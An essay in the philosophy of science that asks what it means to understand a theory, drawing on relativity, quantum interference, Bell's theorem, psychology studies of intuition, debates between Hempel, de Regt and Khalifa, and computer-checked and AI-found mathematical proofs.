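Suppose a ship passes the Earth at 0.8c and its crew launches a probe forwards at 0.8c by their own measurements. Adding the two speeds gives 1.6c, but the formula gives 1.6c/1.64, or about 0.976c. If the crew sends out a flash of light instead, so that u = c, the formula gives exactly c.

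The reason is that the crew and people on Earth measure distance and time differently. After one year on the ship's clocks, the crew finds the probe 0.8 light years ahead. To convert the crew's distance x′ and time t′ into the Earth's, relativity uses x = γ(x′ + vt′) and t = γ(t′ + vx′/c²), where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²), which is 5/3 for this ship. In years and light years, this gives

distance from Earth: 5/3 × (0.8 + 0.8) ≈ 2.67 light years

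time on Earth: 5/3 × (1 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 2.73 years

Dividing the distance by the time gives 0.976c again. The extra term in the second line, 0.8 × 0.8, keeps the probe slower than light. It appears because the crew and people on Earth disagree about which distant events happen at the same moment. So we have to give up the idea that everyone shares a single "now", an intuition more basic than any belief about light.

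Experiments support this. At CERN in 1964, physicists timed gamma rays, a form of light, from particles moving at more than 99.9 per cent of the speed of light. The rays travelled at *c*, rather than at the nearly twice *c* that adding the speeds would give. The train passenger can't notice the difference, because after an hour they are less than an atom's width behind where simple addition would put them.

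Physicists make the formula easier to use by converting each speed into a quantity called rapidity, because rapidities add, unlike speeds. A speed of 0.8*c* has a rapidity of about 1.10, and twice that, 2.20, corresponds to 0.976*c*. The rule becomes intelligible, though no more intuitive, because it is easy to see that no series of boosts will ever reach the speed of light, which corresponds to an infinite rapidity.

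### Opening a path and losing the clicks

Quantum theory changes how probabilities combine, as a simple interferometer with two equal paths shows. A source sends single photons, the smallest units of light, at a half-silvered mirror that reflects half of them and lets the other half through. Ordinary mirrors bring the two paths back together at a second half-silvered mirror, with two detectors behind it.

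If an experimenter blocks one path, the block absorbs half of the photons. The rest reach the second mirror, which divides them equally, so each detector clicks for 25 per cent of the photons sent. When the experimenter removes the block, one detector in a balanced interferometer clicks for 100 per cent of the photons and the other for none. If each photon took one path or the other, and an open path made no difference to a photon that didn't take it, each detector would click for 50 per cent.

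Quantum theory derives this by giving each path an *amplitude*, a number that can be negative or complex. To find the chance of a click, one adds the amplitudes of all the open paths and then squares the size of the total. Each half-silvered mirror multiplies the amplitude by 1/√2 if the photon passes through and by i/√2 if it reflects, where i² = −1. A photon can reach the silent detector by passing through both half-silvered mirrors, with amplitude 1/2, or by reflecting off both, with amplitude −1/2. So at that detector:

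one path open: (1/2)² = 25%

both paths open: (1/2 − 1/2)² = 0

At the other detector, each path includes one reflection and one passage, so both amplitudes are i/2. They add up to i, whose size is 1, so every photon arrives there. The strange assumption, called *superposition*, is that with both paths open, the photon's state is a sum of the states for the two paths. Under Strevens's standard of shallow explanation, physicists may use superposition to explain the clicks before anyone has made philosophical sense of it.

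In 1986 Philippe Grangier, Gérard Roger and Alain Aspect saw this interference with single photons. They also found that when a photon meets one half-silvered mirror, it sets off a detector on one side or the other and hardly ever both, so it does not simply split in two.

But the interferometer result is still compatible with some familiar pictures. Water waves also cancel where a crest meets a trough. Someone could suppose that each photon takes a single path while a wave travels along both and steers it, which would preserve the intuition that things are always somewhere. Showing that intuition cannot be preserved as a whole requires a stronger argument.

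### Bell's theorem

The physicist John Bell found that argument in 1964. Most laboratories use a version that John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt published in 1969, known as CHSH after their initials.

A source sends out pairs of particles, one to Alice and one to Bob, who are far apart. Alice chooses between two measurements, and so does Bob. Every measurement gives either +1 or −1. Suppose that each particle carries an answer for either choice, A₁ and A₂ for Alice's particle and B₁ and B₂ for Bob's, and that neither person's choice affects the other's result. Now consider

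S = A₁B₁ + A₁B₂ + A₂B₁ − A₂B₂ = A₁(B₁ + B₂) + A₂(B₁ − B₂)

Bob's two answers are either equal or opposite. If they are equal, the second bracket is zero and the first is 2 or −2. If they are opposite, the first is zero and the second is 2 or −2. Either way S is 2 or −2 for each pair, so its average over many pairs cannot be more than 2. Alice and Bob can measure only one of the four products on any pair, but they get a fair sample of each product as long as their choices are independent of the answers the particles carry.

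Quantum theory predicts a larger value for some pairs of *entangled* photons, which it describes jointly without giving either a complete state of its own. If Alice and Bob measure polarisation at angles that differ by θ, the average product of their results is cos 2θ. If Alice uses 0 and 45 degrees and Bob uses 22.5 and −22.5 degrees, three of the four combinations differ by 22.5 degrees and give 0.707. The fourth differs by 67.5 degrees and gives −0.707. S is calculated by subtracting this fourth value from the sum of the other three, so it equals 4 × 0.707, or about 2.83.

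The same numbers can be restated as win rates in a game. Alice and Bob win a round if their results match, except that when both choose their second measurement, they win if the results differ. If they can only agree on answers in advance, they win at most 75 per cent of rounds on average. With entangled photons, they can win about 85 per cent.

In 2015 Ronald Hanson's group at Delft University of Technology closed the two main loopholes in a single experiment. They measured electrons in two diamonds 1.3 kilometres apart and finished each pair of measurements before light could have travelled between them, so neither result could have been influenced by the choice of measurement at the other diamond. They also counted every trial, so missing results could not have skewed the sample. Over 245 trials S came to 2.42, with an uncertainty of 0.20. Particles with ready-made answers would still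 have had about a 4 per cent chance of producing a result at least that strong. Later experiments all but ruled out that explanation. In 2023 a group at ETH Zurich measured S as 2.0747, with an uncertainty of only 0.0033, in more than a million trials with superconducting circuits.

So at least one intuitive assumption is false, and the interpretations of quantum theory disagree about which:

- In Bohmian mechanics, particles always have definite positions and a wave guides them, as in the picture that survived the interferometer. But the wave connects distant particles instantly, so the theory gives up locality.
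- In the many-worlds interpretation, each measurement has every possible result, in different branches of the world. This gives up the assumption that Alice gets one answer and not the other.
- In superdeterminism, events in the distant past fix both the particles' answers and the experimenters' choices, so the choices do not give a fair sample.
- Followers of Niels Bohr usually deny that a particle has an answer before someone measures it.

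Whether the last option is enough by itself is disputed. When Alice and Bob measure entangled photons at the same angle, their results always match. Bell argued that if nothing passes between the two sides (locality), the photons must have carried matching answers from the start. On his view, denying ready-made answers therefore means denying locality too. Either way, neither person can use the effect to send a message, because each sees an even mix of +1 and −1 whatever the other does.

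This is the strongest of the three cases because it applies to future theories as well. Huygens could hope for a theory of gravity without action at a distance, and Einstein eventually provided one. But nobody can hope for a theory that restores all the assumptions behind the limit of 2, because the derivation of that limit doesn't depend on quantum theory and any successor will have to reproduce the experimental results. Bell's theorem does not show that nature is beyond human understanding, however. Almost everyone finds its conclusion unacceptable, but the proof takes only a few lines of school algebra, which almost anyone can follow.

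### Must physicists be able to picture the atom?

Almost forty years before Bell, the founders of quantum theory argued about whether a theory may give up *Anschaulichkeit*, a German word that in this dispute meant that people can picture what a theory describes in space and time. In 1925 Werner Heisenberg published a theory of the atom that calculated the frequency and brightness of the light atoms emit and left out the electrons' orbits, which nobody could observe. Erwin Schrödinger published a rival theory in 1926, in which an electron is a wave. He wrote that Heisenberg's theory had repelled him because it lacked *Anschaulichkeit*. In a letter to Wolfgang Pauli, Heisenberg called what Schrödinger wrote about picturability rubbish.

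Schrödinger soon showed that the two theories were mathematically equivalent, so no experiment could settle the argument, which was about what people need from a theory besides correct predictions. He held that people cannot change their habit of thinking in space and time, and cannot understand what they cannot grasp in that way. He said that such things exist, but did not believe that the structure of the atom was one of them. He therefore came close to the definition claim, at least about understanding. He rejected the guarantee claim as a general truth but accepted it for atoms.

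His own theory did not meet this standard for long. The wave of a single electron spreads through ordinary space, but the wave of two electrons needs six dimensions, three for each. Sometimes this wave cannot be divided into two separate waves in three dimensions, and the electrons are then entangled. Bell's theorem depends on entanglement, which Schrödinger's picture of waves in ordinary space left out.

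Heisenberg responded by redefining *anschaulich*, which he put in the title of his 1927 paper on the uncertainty principle. He explained that we understand a theory in this sense when we can see its experimental consequences qualitatively in all simple cases and find no contradictions in it. De Regt builds his own account of intelligibility on this redefinition in *Space-time Visualisation and the Intelligibility of Physical Theories* (2001), and argues that physicists can find a theory intelligible without visualising it. In *Visualization as a tool for understanding* (2014), he adds that pictures are still an effective way to reach understanding, and extends the argument to quantum field theory.

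Heisenberg's definition is more useful because it lets physicists say that they understand the interferometer. Someone who has learned to add amplitudes can tell without a calculation that blocking a path will make the silent detector start clicking. But the new definition also makes it easier to miss Schrödinger's complaint. He wanted to know what is in the interferometer between emission and detection, which physicists can't learn just by being able to predict the clicks.

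### Yudkowsky's argument that reality is never weird

Heisenberg changed the standard for calling a theory intuitive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, instead wants people to change their intuitions. In *Think Like Reality*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, he writes that quantum physics is not weird and that "You are weird" for expecting the world to consist of little billiard balls.

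Yudkowsky treats an intuition as a model that makes some events seem likely and others unlikely. Evolution gave people a model that suits lasting objects moving in three dimensions, because that was what they had to deal with. A model that keeps making true facts seem unlikely is a bad model. So once we have checked that a strange fact is true, the intuition must be wrong, and calling the fact bizarre only keeps us thinking with a model we know is wrong. Yudkowsky concludes that we should reshape our intuitions until the universe looks normal. He grants that nobody can force this, and that it is pointless to pretend quantum physics feels natural when it doesn't.

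In *Quantum Explanations* he applies this to teaching. Courses usually follow the history of physics, so students first hear that matter behaves like particles, then like waves, and end up as confused as physicists once were. He compares this to starting chemistry students on the four elements. He would begin with the quantum rules and derive everyday objects from them later, so that each student becomes a native of a quantum universe rather than "a reluctant tourist".

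The first half of the argument is sound. Strangeness depends on what a person expects, and people expect the wrong things because the triangles they meet in ordinary life are small and the trains are slow. A feeling of strangeness is therefore weak evidence against a well-tested theory. Yudkowsky also allows that a strange claim may be factually mistaken, since he tells readers to check it before blaming themselves.

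It is less clear what people should retrain their intuitions to match. Bell's theorem shows that some ordinary assumption is false, but not which one. Yudkowsky calls reality a cloud of amplitude and favours many worlds, but a Bohmian would train students to expect particles with definite positions and instant connections between them. Readers raised similar objections when the essay appeared on the blog Overcoming Bias. He conceded in the comments that quantum mechanics had been a poor first example, because one should be very sure what reality is before conforming to it. Another reader pointed out that someone who has made the current theory feel normal may find it harder to accept the next one. The physicist Hermann von Helmholtz ran this risk in 1847, when he wrote that nature is completely comprehensible only if physicists can reduce it to attractions and repulsions that depend on distance.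 Within twenty years Maxwell was describing electricity and magnetism with fields instead.

The other half of the argument assumes that people can reshape their intuitions. Psychologists have studied how training affects intuitions for more than forty years.

### Does training replace intuition?

In 1980 McCloskey, Caramazza and Green asked university students to draw the path of a ball after it leaves a curved tube lying flat. With no sideways force on it, the ball goes straight. The Christian Science Monitor's *Naive physics* reports that 33 per cent of the students drew a curved path for a C-shaped tube, 51 per cent for a spiral tube, and 30 per cent for a ball whirling on a string that broke. Thirty-two of the 47 students had taken at least one physics course. In interviews, some said that the tube gives the ball a curving "momentum" that gradually wears off, an idea that resembles the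 medieval theory of impetus.

Physics courses seem to make curved answers less common. Jennings and Davies (2017), in *The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief*, put the average rate of curved answers in earlier studies at about 36 per cent overall and 49 per cent among people with no physics education. Part of that gap may be due to students who already think clearly about motion being more likely to choose physics.

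Other experiments suggest that people do not apply a single wrong theory of motion to every problem. Kaiser, Jonides and Alexander (1986), in *Intuitive reasoning about abstract and familiar physics problems*, showed 80 students a real spiral tube. Only 31 drew a straight path for a ball leaving it, but 53 did so for water, perhaps because they had used garden hoses. Among those who were right about the water, 58 per cent were also right about the ball if they had answered the water question first, compared with 37 per cent if they had answered it second. With so few students, this difference could easily be due to chance, and it disappeared in a second experiment, in which students first answered questions about both water and a rifle with a curved barrel. Jennings and Davies found that students did much better when they tried to catch a real ball coming out of a spiral than when they drew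 or chose its path. The comparison is rough, since a catch counted as correct if the hand came within an inch of the ball's path.

These results partly support Yudkowsky and partly count against him. People have correct intuitions about straight-line motion and seem to get them from experience. But the intuitions they form about hoses and catching do not carry over to a ball on paper, although the physics is the same. Nobody has everyday experience of anything that behaves like an open path in an interferometer.

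A wrong answer may mean only that someone never learned the right one, so other psychologists have looked at how quickly people give right answers. Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel asked students to judge statements as true or false as fast as they could. Some statements fit both science and intuition, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth". In others the two conflicted, as in "The Earth revolves around the sun". *Ghosts of Theories Past* (2011), an early version of the study with 65 students, covered ten subjects, from fractions to evolution. In all ten, students were less accurate on the counter-intuitive statements. In mechanics, for example, they got 50 per cent of these right, against 78 per cent of the others. They were also slower on them, by 0.1 to 0.6 seconds depending on the subject, and were still slower when only right answers were counted. Scientific American reported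 that the full study, in 2012, used 200 statements and 150 students and found the conflict for 86 per cent of the 50 concepts it covered.

Shtulman and Valcarcel conclude that learning science suppresses childhood theories without replacing them. Their results fit this, but differences in practice could also explain some of the delay. People hear that rocks are matter more often than they hear that air is, and they may be slower on facts they have practiced less, even if no older theory interferes.

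Tests of scientists provide limited evidence about the effect of practice. Shtulman and Harrington (2016), in *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan*, repeated the task with 104 students and 48 older adults. The older adults included ten science professors, who were more accurate than the other older adults but still took 0.46 seconds longer over counter-intuitive statements than over intuitive ones. The delay was 0.82 seconds for humanities professors and 0.72 seconds for non-professors. Shtulman and Harrington found no reliable difference between these delays, but with only ten scientists they could have missed a real one.

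Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, tested another intuition, that natural things exist for a purpose. Physical scientists from leading American universities judged explanations such as "moss forms around rocks in order to stop soil erosion", either under time pressure or with no time limit. Under time pressure they accepted more of these false explanations but stayed accurate on the control items, so haste had not made them careless in general. Students and other adults showed the same shift. The scientists accepted fewer false explanations overall than those two groups, but no fewer than humanities scholars did in a second study. Long education therefore seems to weaken the intuition, and a career in science does not seem to weaken it further.

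But a physicist may think about moss no more often than a historian does. Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, raise this problem with research in their field, including Shtulman's study of professors, and tried to avoid it by training people directly. They gave 138 students a seven-minute tutorial on either living things or matter, which explained the science and corrected common mistakes. The students' accuracy on counter-intuitive statements about the subject they had studied rose from 81 to 92 per cent. The extra time they needed for such statements fell from 138 to 101 milliseconds on average, but it fell about as much in the subject they had not studied, which suggests that the gain in speed came from practice with the task and not from the tutorial. Young and Shtulman (2020), in *How Children's Cognitive Reflection Shapes Their Science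 Understanding*, had already found a similar gain in accuracy, without a gain in speed, among primary-school children.

Seven minutes is very little training, and none of these experiments tested physicists on amplitudes or rapidities. They don't show whether someone who starts with the quantum rules, as Yudkowsky recommends, could come to feel at home with them, but they make it doubtful that the old expectations would disappear. A reader of his essay on Overcoming Bias suggested the more modest aim of developing good intuition about things that still seem strange. The science professors came close to this, since they usually knew the right answer but needed an extra half second to give it. The Earth's orbit presumably still explains the seasons to people who hesitate in this way.

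## Is a correct derivation enough for understanding?

People can learn to use a theory that always feels strange to them. But someone may also derive the right result from a theory without seeing how that result comes about, like a student who puts numbers into a formula. Carl Hempel, who proposed the deductive-nomological model with Oppenheim, thought that a correct derivation explains its result whether or not anyone finds it illuminating. Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, two Dutch philosophers of physics, think that scientists understand a phenomenon only when they have a theory of it that they find intelligible.

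### Hempel's comparison with proof

Hempel knew that explaining something to a person ordinarily means making it clear to that person. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), he set this sense aside because it varies with the audience. An account of a radio's circuits may make the reception clear to an engineer but baffle a child. He wanted a concept of explanation that, like mathematical proof, does not depend on the audience, and he thought that a derivation from true laws explains in this sense.

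In *Intelligibility is Necessary for Scientific Explanation, but Accuracy May Not Be*, Braverman, Clevenger and colleagues list some of the cases behind this view. Newton's law of gravitation was unfamiliar when he published it. Historians explain the actions of paranoid people few readers can empathise with. Later philosophers added accounts too complex for anyone to take in, such as a computer simulation of the human nervous system.

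The first two cases show that an explanation need not be familiar or invite empathy. They show less about intelligibility, since Newton's readers could learn to work with an unfamiliar law. The simulation is the only case that nobody can follow, and the two sides dispute whether it explains anything.

### Why a heated gas presses harder

As de Regt, Leonelli and Eigner (2009) point out, understanding always involves someone who understands. De Regt and Dieks (2005), in *A contextual approach to scientific understanding*, ask what that person must be able to do. They start from the fact that scientists have to decide how to apply a theory. Hardly anything follows from Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration) until somebody decides to treat the Earth and Moon as two points, or a pendulum as a weight on a weightless string. There is no fixed procedure for making these choices,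 so scientists need skill as well as a theory, and a theory that suits one group's skills may not suit another's.

De Regt and Dieks call a theory T intelligible to scientists in a context C if they can "recognise qualitatively characteristic consequences of T without performing exact calculations". In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), De Regt adds that scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if it has an explanation that rests on an intelligible theory, agrees with observation and does not contradict itself. In *Kelvin's dictum revived*, he treats mechanical models and pictures as useful routes to understanding, but not the only ones.

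De Regt and Dieks illustrate their criterion with the pressure of a gas. Suppose someone heats a sealed steel canister of gas. According to the kinetic theory, the gas consists of molecules that fly about and bounce off the walls, and heating speeds them up. The University of Calgary's *The Kinetic-Molecular Theory Explains the Behavior of Gases, Part I* concludes without any arithmetic that the pressure rises because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. Someone who reasons like this can also see that a leak would lower the pressure, because fewer molecules would hit the walls, and that squeezing the gas into half the space would raise it.

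The same picture guides the exact calculation. Imagine a molecule of mass m moving at speed v straight back and forth between two opposite walls of a cubic box with sides of length L. It transfers momentum 2mv at each hit and returns to the same wall after a time 2L/v, so the average force on that wall is

2mv ÷ (2L/v) = mv²/L

One factor of v is there because a faster molecule hits harder, and the other because it hits more often. Real molecules move in all directions, so on average only a third of v² counts towards any one pair of walls. Adding up the forces from N molecules and dividing by the wall's area, L², gives the formula in the University of Central Florida's *Chapter 13 Temperature, Kinetic Theory, and the Gas Laws*:

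PV = ⅓ × N × m × (average of v²)

The average of v² is proportional to the absolute temperature, so if the canister warms from 20 to 80 degrees Celsius (293 to 353 kelvin), its pressure rises by about 20 per cent. De Regt and Dieks stress that scientists first understand roughly what will happen, and that this gives them a reason to calculate and a direction for the calculation.

Hempel's model also allows a shorter derivation that doesn't involve molecules. By Amontons's law, the pressure of a gas at fixed volume is proportional to its absolute temperature, so heating the gas from 293 K to 353 K raises its pressure by the same 20 per cent. Most people would say that this leaves out why the pressure rises. But de Regt and Dieks's criterion does not obviously exclude it, because anyone who knows Amontons's law can also tell without calculating that heating the gas raises its pressure.

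In *Understanding, explanation, and intelligibility*, a review of de Regt's book, Lawler raises this problem in general terms, arguing that the criterion commits de Regt to the view that citing a correlation can provide understanding. Lawler adds that de Regt offers the criterion only as a sufficient condition, so a theory that fails it might be intelligible in some other way. The criterion therefore cannot serve as a test, although de Regt sometimes uses it as one. Lawler would treat the ability to see a theory's consequences as a sign of understanding it, not as what the understanding consists in. This works well for the gas. Someone who knows only Amontons's law can foresee the effect of heating, while someone with the molecular picture can also foresee the effects of leaks and squeezing, and so shows more signs of understanding.

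### Huygens followed the theory he rejected

Ducheyne, in *Understanding (in) Newton's Argument for Universal Gravitation*, tests the criterion on Huygens. In 1690 Huygens looked for an "intelligible" cause of gravity, one that worked by contact, which ruled out attraction. Yet he understood Newton's theory well enough to find a measurement that could test it against his own.

The measurement used pendulums. In 1672 and 1673 the astronomer Jean Richer found that a pendulum that beats seconds must be shorter at Cayenne, near the equator, than in Paris, which means that gravity is weaker there. Huygens attributed this to the Earth's rotation alone, which would make gravity about one part in 289 weaker at the equator than at the poles. On Newton's theory, rotation also makes the Earth bulge at the equator, and every particle of the bulging Earth attracts, which raises the difference to about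 one part in 230. Measurements were not good enough to settle the matter until the eighteenth century, when they favoured Newton.

Ducheyne concludes that scientists can understand a theory, both roughly and in exact detail, while rejecting its whole idea of explanation. He therefore thinks de Regt and Dieks ask too much by also requiring the theory to have virtues the scientist values, such as giving the right kind of cause.

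Huygens meets the criterion as worded, because he could see what followed from universal attraction. The objection applies instead to the further claim that scientists calculate because they already find a theory intelligible, since Huygens calculated with a theory whose central idea he found unintelligible. Hubert and Malfatti (2022) report in *Towards Ideal Understanding* that De Regt later separated two kinds of intelligibility. A theory is scientifically intelligible to people who can use its tools to predict and explain, and metaphysically intelligible to people whose picture of the world it fits. Newton's theory was intelligible to Huygens only in the scientific sense.

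Hubert and Malfatti think de Regt should have gone further and removed metaphysics from intelligibility altogether. They mention astronomers who mastered astrology for the money, and people like Richard Dawkins who can follow a creationist's reasoning without being tempted by it. In their account, fit with a scientist's other beliefs is a separate condition, required only for *ideal* understanding. This seems right, because otherwise we would have to say Huygens failed to understand a theory he understood better than most people who accepted it.

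### Khalifa's alternative

The philosopher Kareem Khalifa has broader doubts about de Regt's account. De Regt says intelligent design is not an intelligible theory because nobody can use its principles to build specific explanations that fit the facts. But he accepts psychology and sociology, whose principles he admits are loose, and Khalifa does not see how he distinguishes the two cases. Khalifa also thinks de Regt has not made clear what it takes for an explanation to rest on a theory. This matters because a just-so story, made up to fit the facts, might agree with observation, contradict nothing and be very easy to use.

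De Regt could answer that a story made up for one fact usually has few other consequences to recognise. He has more difficulty with the flagpole, because he accepts that in some contexts the length of a shadow explains the height of the pole. Philosophers' usual example is a tower whose owner chose its height so that the shadow would fall on a certain spot. But the owner's plan causes the tower's height, so the example does not show that an effect can explain its cause.

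In Khalifa's account, someone minimally understands why something happens if they believe a correct or nearly correct explanation of it. Their understanding improves as they grasp more of the correct explanations and how these fit together, and as their grasp comes to resemble scientific knowledge. On this view, a student who memorizes and believes the derivation of gas pressure already has some understanding. De Regt would reply that the student has not shown any ability to use the theory. In *Scientific understanding*, De Regt (2015) identifies understanding with a skill rather than a kind of knowledge, and concludes that even a fictional model can provide it. The pressure formula itself relies on such a model, since it treats molecules as points that do not attract each other.

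Khalifa can allow for that, since the formula is nearly right for ordinary gases. Galileo's theory of the tides shows the difference between the two accounts more clearly. Anyone who grasps the comparison with the barge can easily use the theory to make predictions. On Khalifa's account, it gives no understanding of the tides because it is false. De Regt can also exclude it, but only because the theory by itself predicts one high tide a day, which conflicts with observation. So neither philosopher thinks that ease of use is enough for understanding.

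### Is quantum mechanics already understood?

Physicists who can predict without calculating how an interferometer's detectors will respond meet de Regt and Dieks's criterion, at least for that part of quantum theory. *Understanding and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (Luo, 2023) argues that the criterion is therefore too weak. Yet Richard Feynman, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on quantum theory, said that "nobody really understands quantum mechanics", and many physicists still agree with him.

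De Regt replies that Feynman cannot have meant the theory itself, which students have to understand to pass their exams. He takes Feynman to mean that even experts struggle to see how one can understand the world if the theory is true. Luo does not think this helps, because De Regt also writes that quantum theory explains many phenomena and that physicists who think it can only describe and predict them are mistaken. If the theory is intelligible and its explanations are good, De Regt's own criterion implies that physicists understand the phenomena too. It is then unclear what Feynman thought nobody understood, or what Bohmians and defenders of many worlds are arguing about. Luo considers several ways to resolve this and finds none plausible.

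The problem is less serious if understanding comes in degrees. De Regt says it does, though Lawler points out that his criterion for understanding phenomena doesn't allow for degrees. Hubert and Malfatti suggest that someone who fully understands a theory also knows what the world would be like if it were true, including what things are made of. By this standard, physicists understand the pattern of clicks but not what lies behind it. Schrödinger complained about this gap, and interpretations of quantum mechanics differ over how to fill it. Feynman's view of what lies behind the clicks is therefore compatible with de Regt's view of the pattern.

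### What people call an explanation

These arguments rely on what philosophers are willing to call explanation or understanding. Braverman and colleagues asked other people. They recruited 297 online workers in the United States and kept the answers of 259, after removing those who had taken part before. Each participant read three stories about an account of how life, colour experiences or gamma-ray bursts arise. In one, a Dr Nikro works out how brain cells produce colour experiences, and any specialist who studied his calculations would understand them. In other versions the account is too complex for anyone to follow, or it refers to properties so exotic that no one could conceive of them. Participants rated how far they agreed that the account was an explanation, from −3 to 3. The researchers compared people who had taken at least five college science courses with people who had taken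 fewer. The average ratings were:

| The account in the story | Five or more science courses | Fewer than five |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists can follow it, and it is correct | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| Specialists can follow it, and it may be correct | 0.97 | 1.31 |
| Specialists can follow it, but it turns out to be false | 0.09 | −0.14 |
| Only beings with better memory and attention could follow it | 0.29 | 0.35 |
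| Only beings who think in extra dimensions could follow it | −0.36 | −0.24 |
| The text is too complex for anyone | −0.73 | −0.71 |
| The simulation is too complex for anyone | −0.37 | −0.61 |
| The properties are too exotic for anyone | −1.10 | −0.86 |

Both groups gave lower ratings to accounts that nobody could follow, which we would not expect if they shared Hempel's concept. But the evidence from the people with more training is weak. Because the researchers made 18 comparisons, they counted a difference only if chance would produce one that large less than 0.27 per cent of the time. In the trained group, only the exotic properties met this threshold. The figure was 0.4 per cent for the complex text and 2.8 per cent for the simulation. Each of these averages comes from fewer than 40 answers, so the study may have been too small to detect an effect of complexity in the trained group.

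The paper's title is also stronger than its results. If people thought that an explanation must be intelligible, they should have rated the impossible cases close to −3, but the averages are near the middle of the scale. The trained group rated even the correct and understandable account only 0.77. Participants never saw the accounts themselves and had to rely on the story's descriptions of them. Braverman and colleagues acknowledge that someone who has taken five science courses is not necessarily a scientist.

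Two other results bear on the definition claim, which is about what *humans* find intelligible. The trained group did not rate an account reliably lower when only beings with better memories could follow it, so they may be willing to accept explanations that no human can grasp, as long as some other being could. They also did not rate accounts reliably lower when they turned out to be false, although Hempel required true premises. People speak of Galileo's explanation of the tides while knowing it is wrong. If everyday usage is that loose about truth, philosophers have little reason to rely on it to decide whether explanations must be intelligible.

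### Proofs that nobody can take in

When a derivation in physics leaves people dissatisfied, the reason may be a missing step, since these derivations depend on approximations and unstated assumptions. A *machine-checked proof* in mathematics has no missing steps. Every step is written in a formal language, and a program such as Lean verifies that it follows by a fixed rule from the axioms or earlier steps. If a correct derivation were all anyone could want, mathematicians would have no further use for a theorem's proof once Lean had accepted it.

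But mathematicians have long distinguished between proving *that* something is true and showing *why*. Take the formula

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

The formula 1 + 2 + ... + n = n(n + 1)/2 holds for n = 1. If it holds for some n, then adding n + 1 to both sides gives (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 on the right, so it also holds for the next number, and therefore for every n. This proof has no gaps, but it doesn't show where the formula came from. Another proof uses two rows, with the numbers from 1 to n in order in the first and in reverse order in the second. Each of the n columns adds up to n + 1, so the two rows together make n(n + 1), and one row makes half of that. Someone who has seen this proof can tell at once that the same trick will work for 5 + 8 + 11 + 14.

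The four-colour theorem made this distinction a public issue. According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with more than a thousand hours of computer time. Their strategy is not hard to follow. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take the smallest of them. Every map contains a country with at most five neighbours. If that country has three or fewer, we can remove it, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put it back in a colour its neighbours do not use. The same idea works for four neighbours after some recolouring, but it fails for five, as Percy Heawood showed in 1890 when he found the mistake in a proof that mathematicians had accepted for eleven years.

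Appel and Haken replaced the single country with a list of more than a thousand small groups of countries. They showed that the smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of these groups. For each group, a computer then checked that a four-colouring of the rest of the map could always be adjusted and extended to the group, so no such map exists. A reader can understand why this would prove the theorem, but not why every group passes the check, only that the computer found that each one does.

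Many mathematicians were unhappy with the computer proof of the four colour theorem. The geometer William Thurston wrote in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that this had little to do with doubt that the proof was correct. He thought people wanted to understand the theorem as well as know that it was true. Georges Gonthier's 2005 verification of the whole proof in Coq, a proof checker like Lean, supports this view. It answered the remaining worries about programming errors but did not make it any clearer why four colours are enough.

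Thurston learned from his own career that even proofs written by a human can fail to give readers understanding. As a young man he proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the field. He had assumed they wanted answers, but he came to think they wanted "personal understanding", and that his papers had given them results without the way of thinking that led to them.

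### The computer-science proofs of autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, AI systems settled several famous questions in theoretical computer science within about a month. One concerned 3-SAT, a logic problem about n statements that can each be true or false. The task is to find out whether any of the 2ⁿ combinations satisfies a list of conditions, each of which offers three alternatives. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time any method takes grows at least as fast as 2^(δn), for some fixed number δ above zero. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in work the company released on 26 October, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), which presents a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. An internal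 Claude model found the core of this refutation without human input.

OpenAI's refutation came with a Lean proof. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), describes how researchers posted simpler proofs within days. A simpler proof adds very little certainty to a result that Lean has already verified. Presumably the researchers wanted an argument that people could read, teach and build on.

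Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams did similar work on two other problems. The 3SUM problem is to find out whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. The other problem, APSP, is to find the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. The obvious methods take about n² steps for 3SUM and n³ for APSP, and computer scientists had assumed that no method could lower either exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (October 2026) lowers them to 1.9992 and 2.9995. With a billion numbers, the new exponent for 3SUM would save less than two per cent of the steps, all else being equal, so the result is of theoretical interest. Vassilevska Williams explained in a note that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, and that she and Alman had simplified and strengthened it. That they could strengthen it suggests that they could see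 what would follow from changing the argument, which is close to what de Regt and Dieks mean by intelligibility.

In early November an AI system at the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026), the result means that a quantum computer answering a yes-or-no question cannot, on most random inputs, use exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer. Lean certified this proof too. Scott Aaronson, who had posed the conjecture with one other person, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. People can therefore follow this proof even though a machine found it, while nobody can follow in full the proof that Appel and Haken designed.

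Researchers cannot always count on this. The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in the field, wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under its experimental rules, authors may use AI, but each submission must include a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and nobody may submit more than five. The two previous conferences each attracted about 800 papers, while the public list for 2027 had 1,665 in November. Fortnow reports in *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026) that a group of theory faculty has proposed that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's recent works and test how well the candidate understands them.

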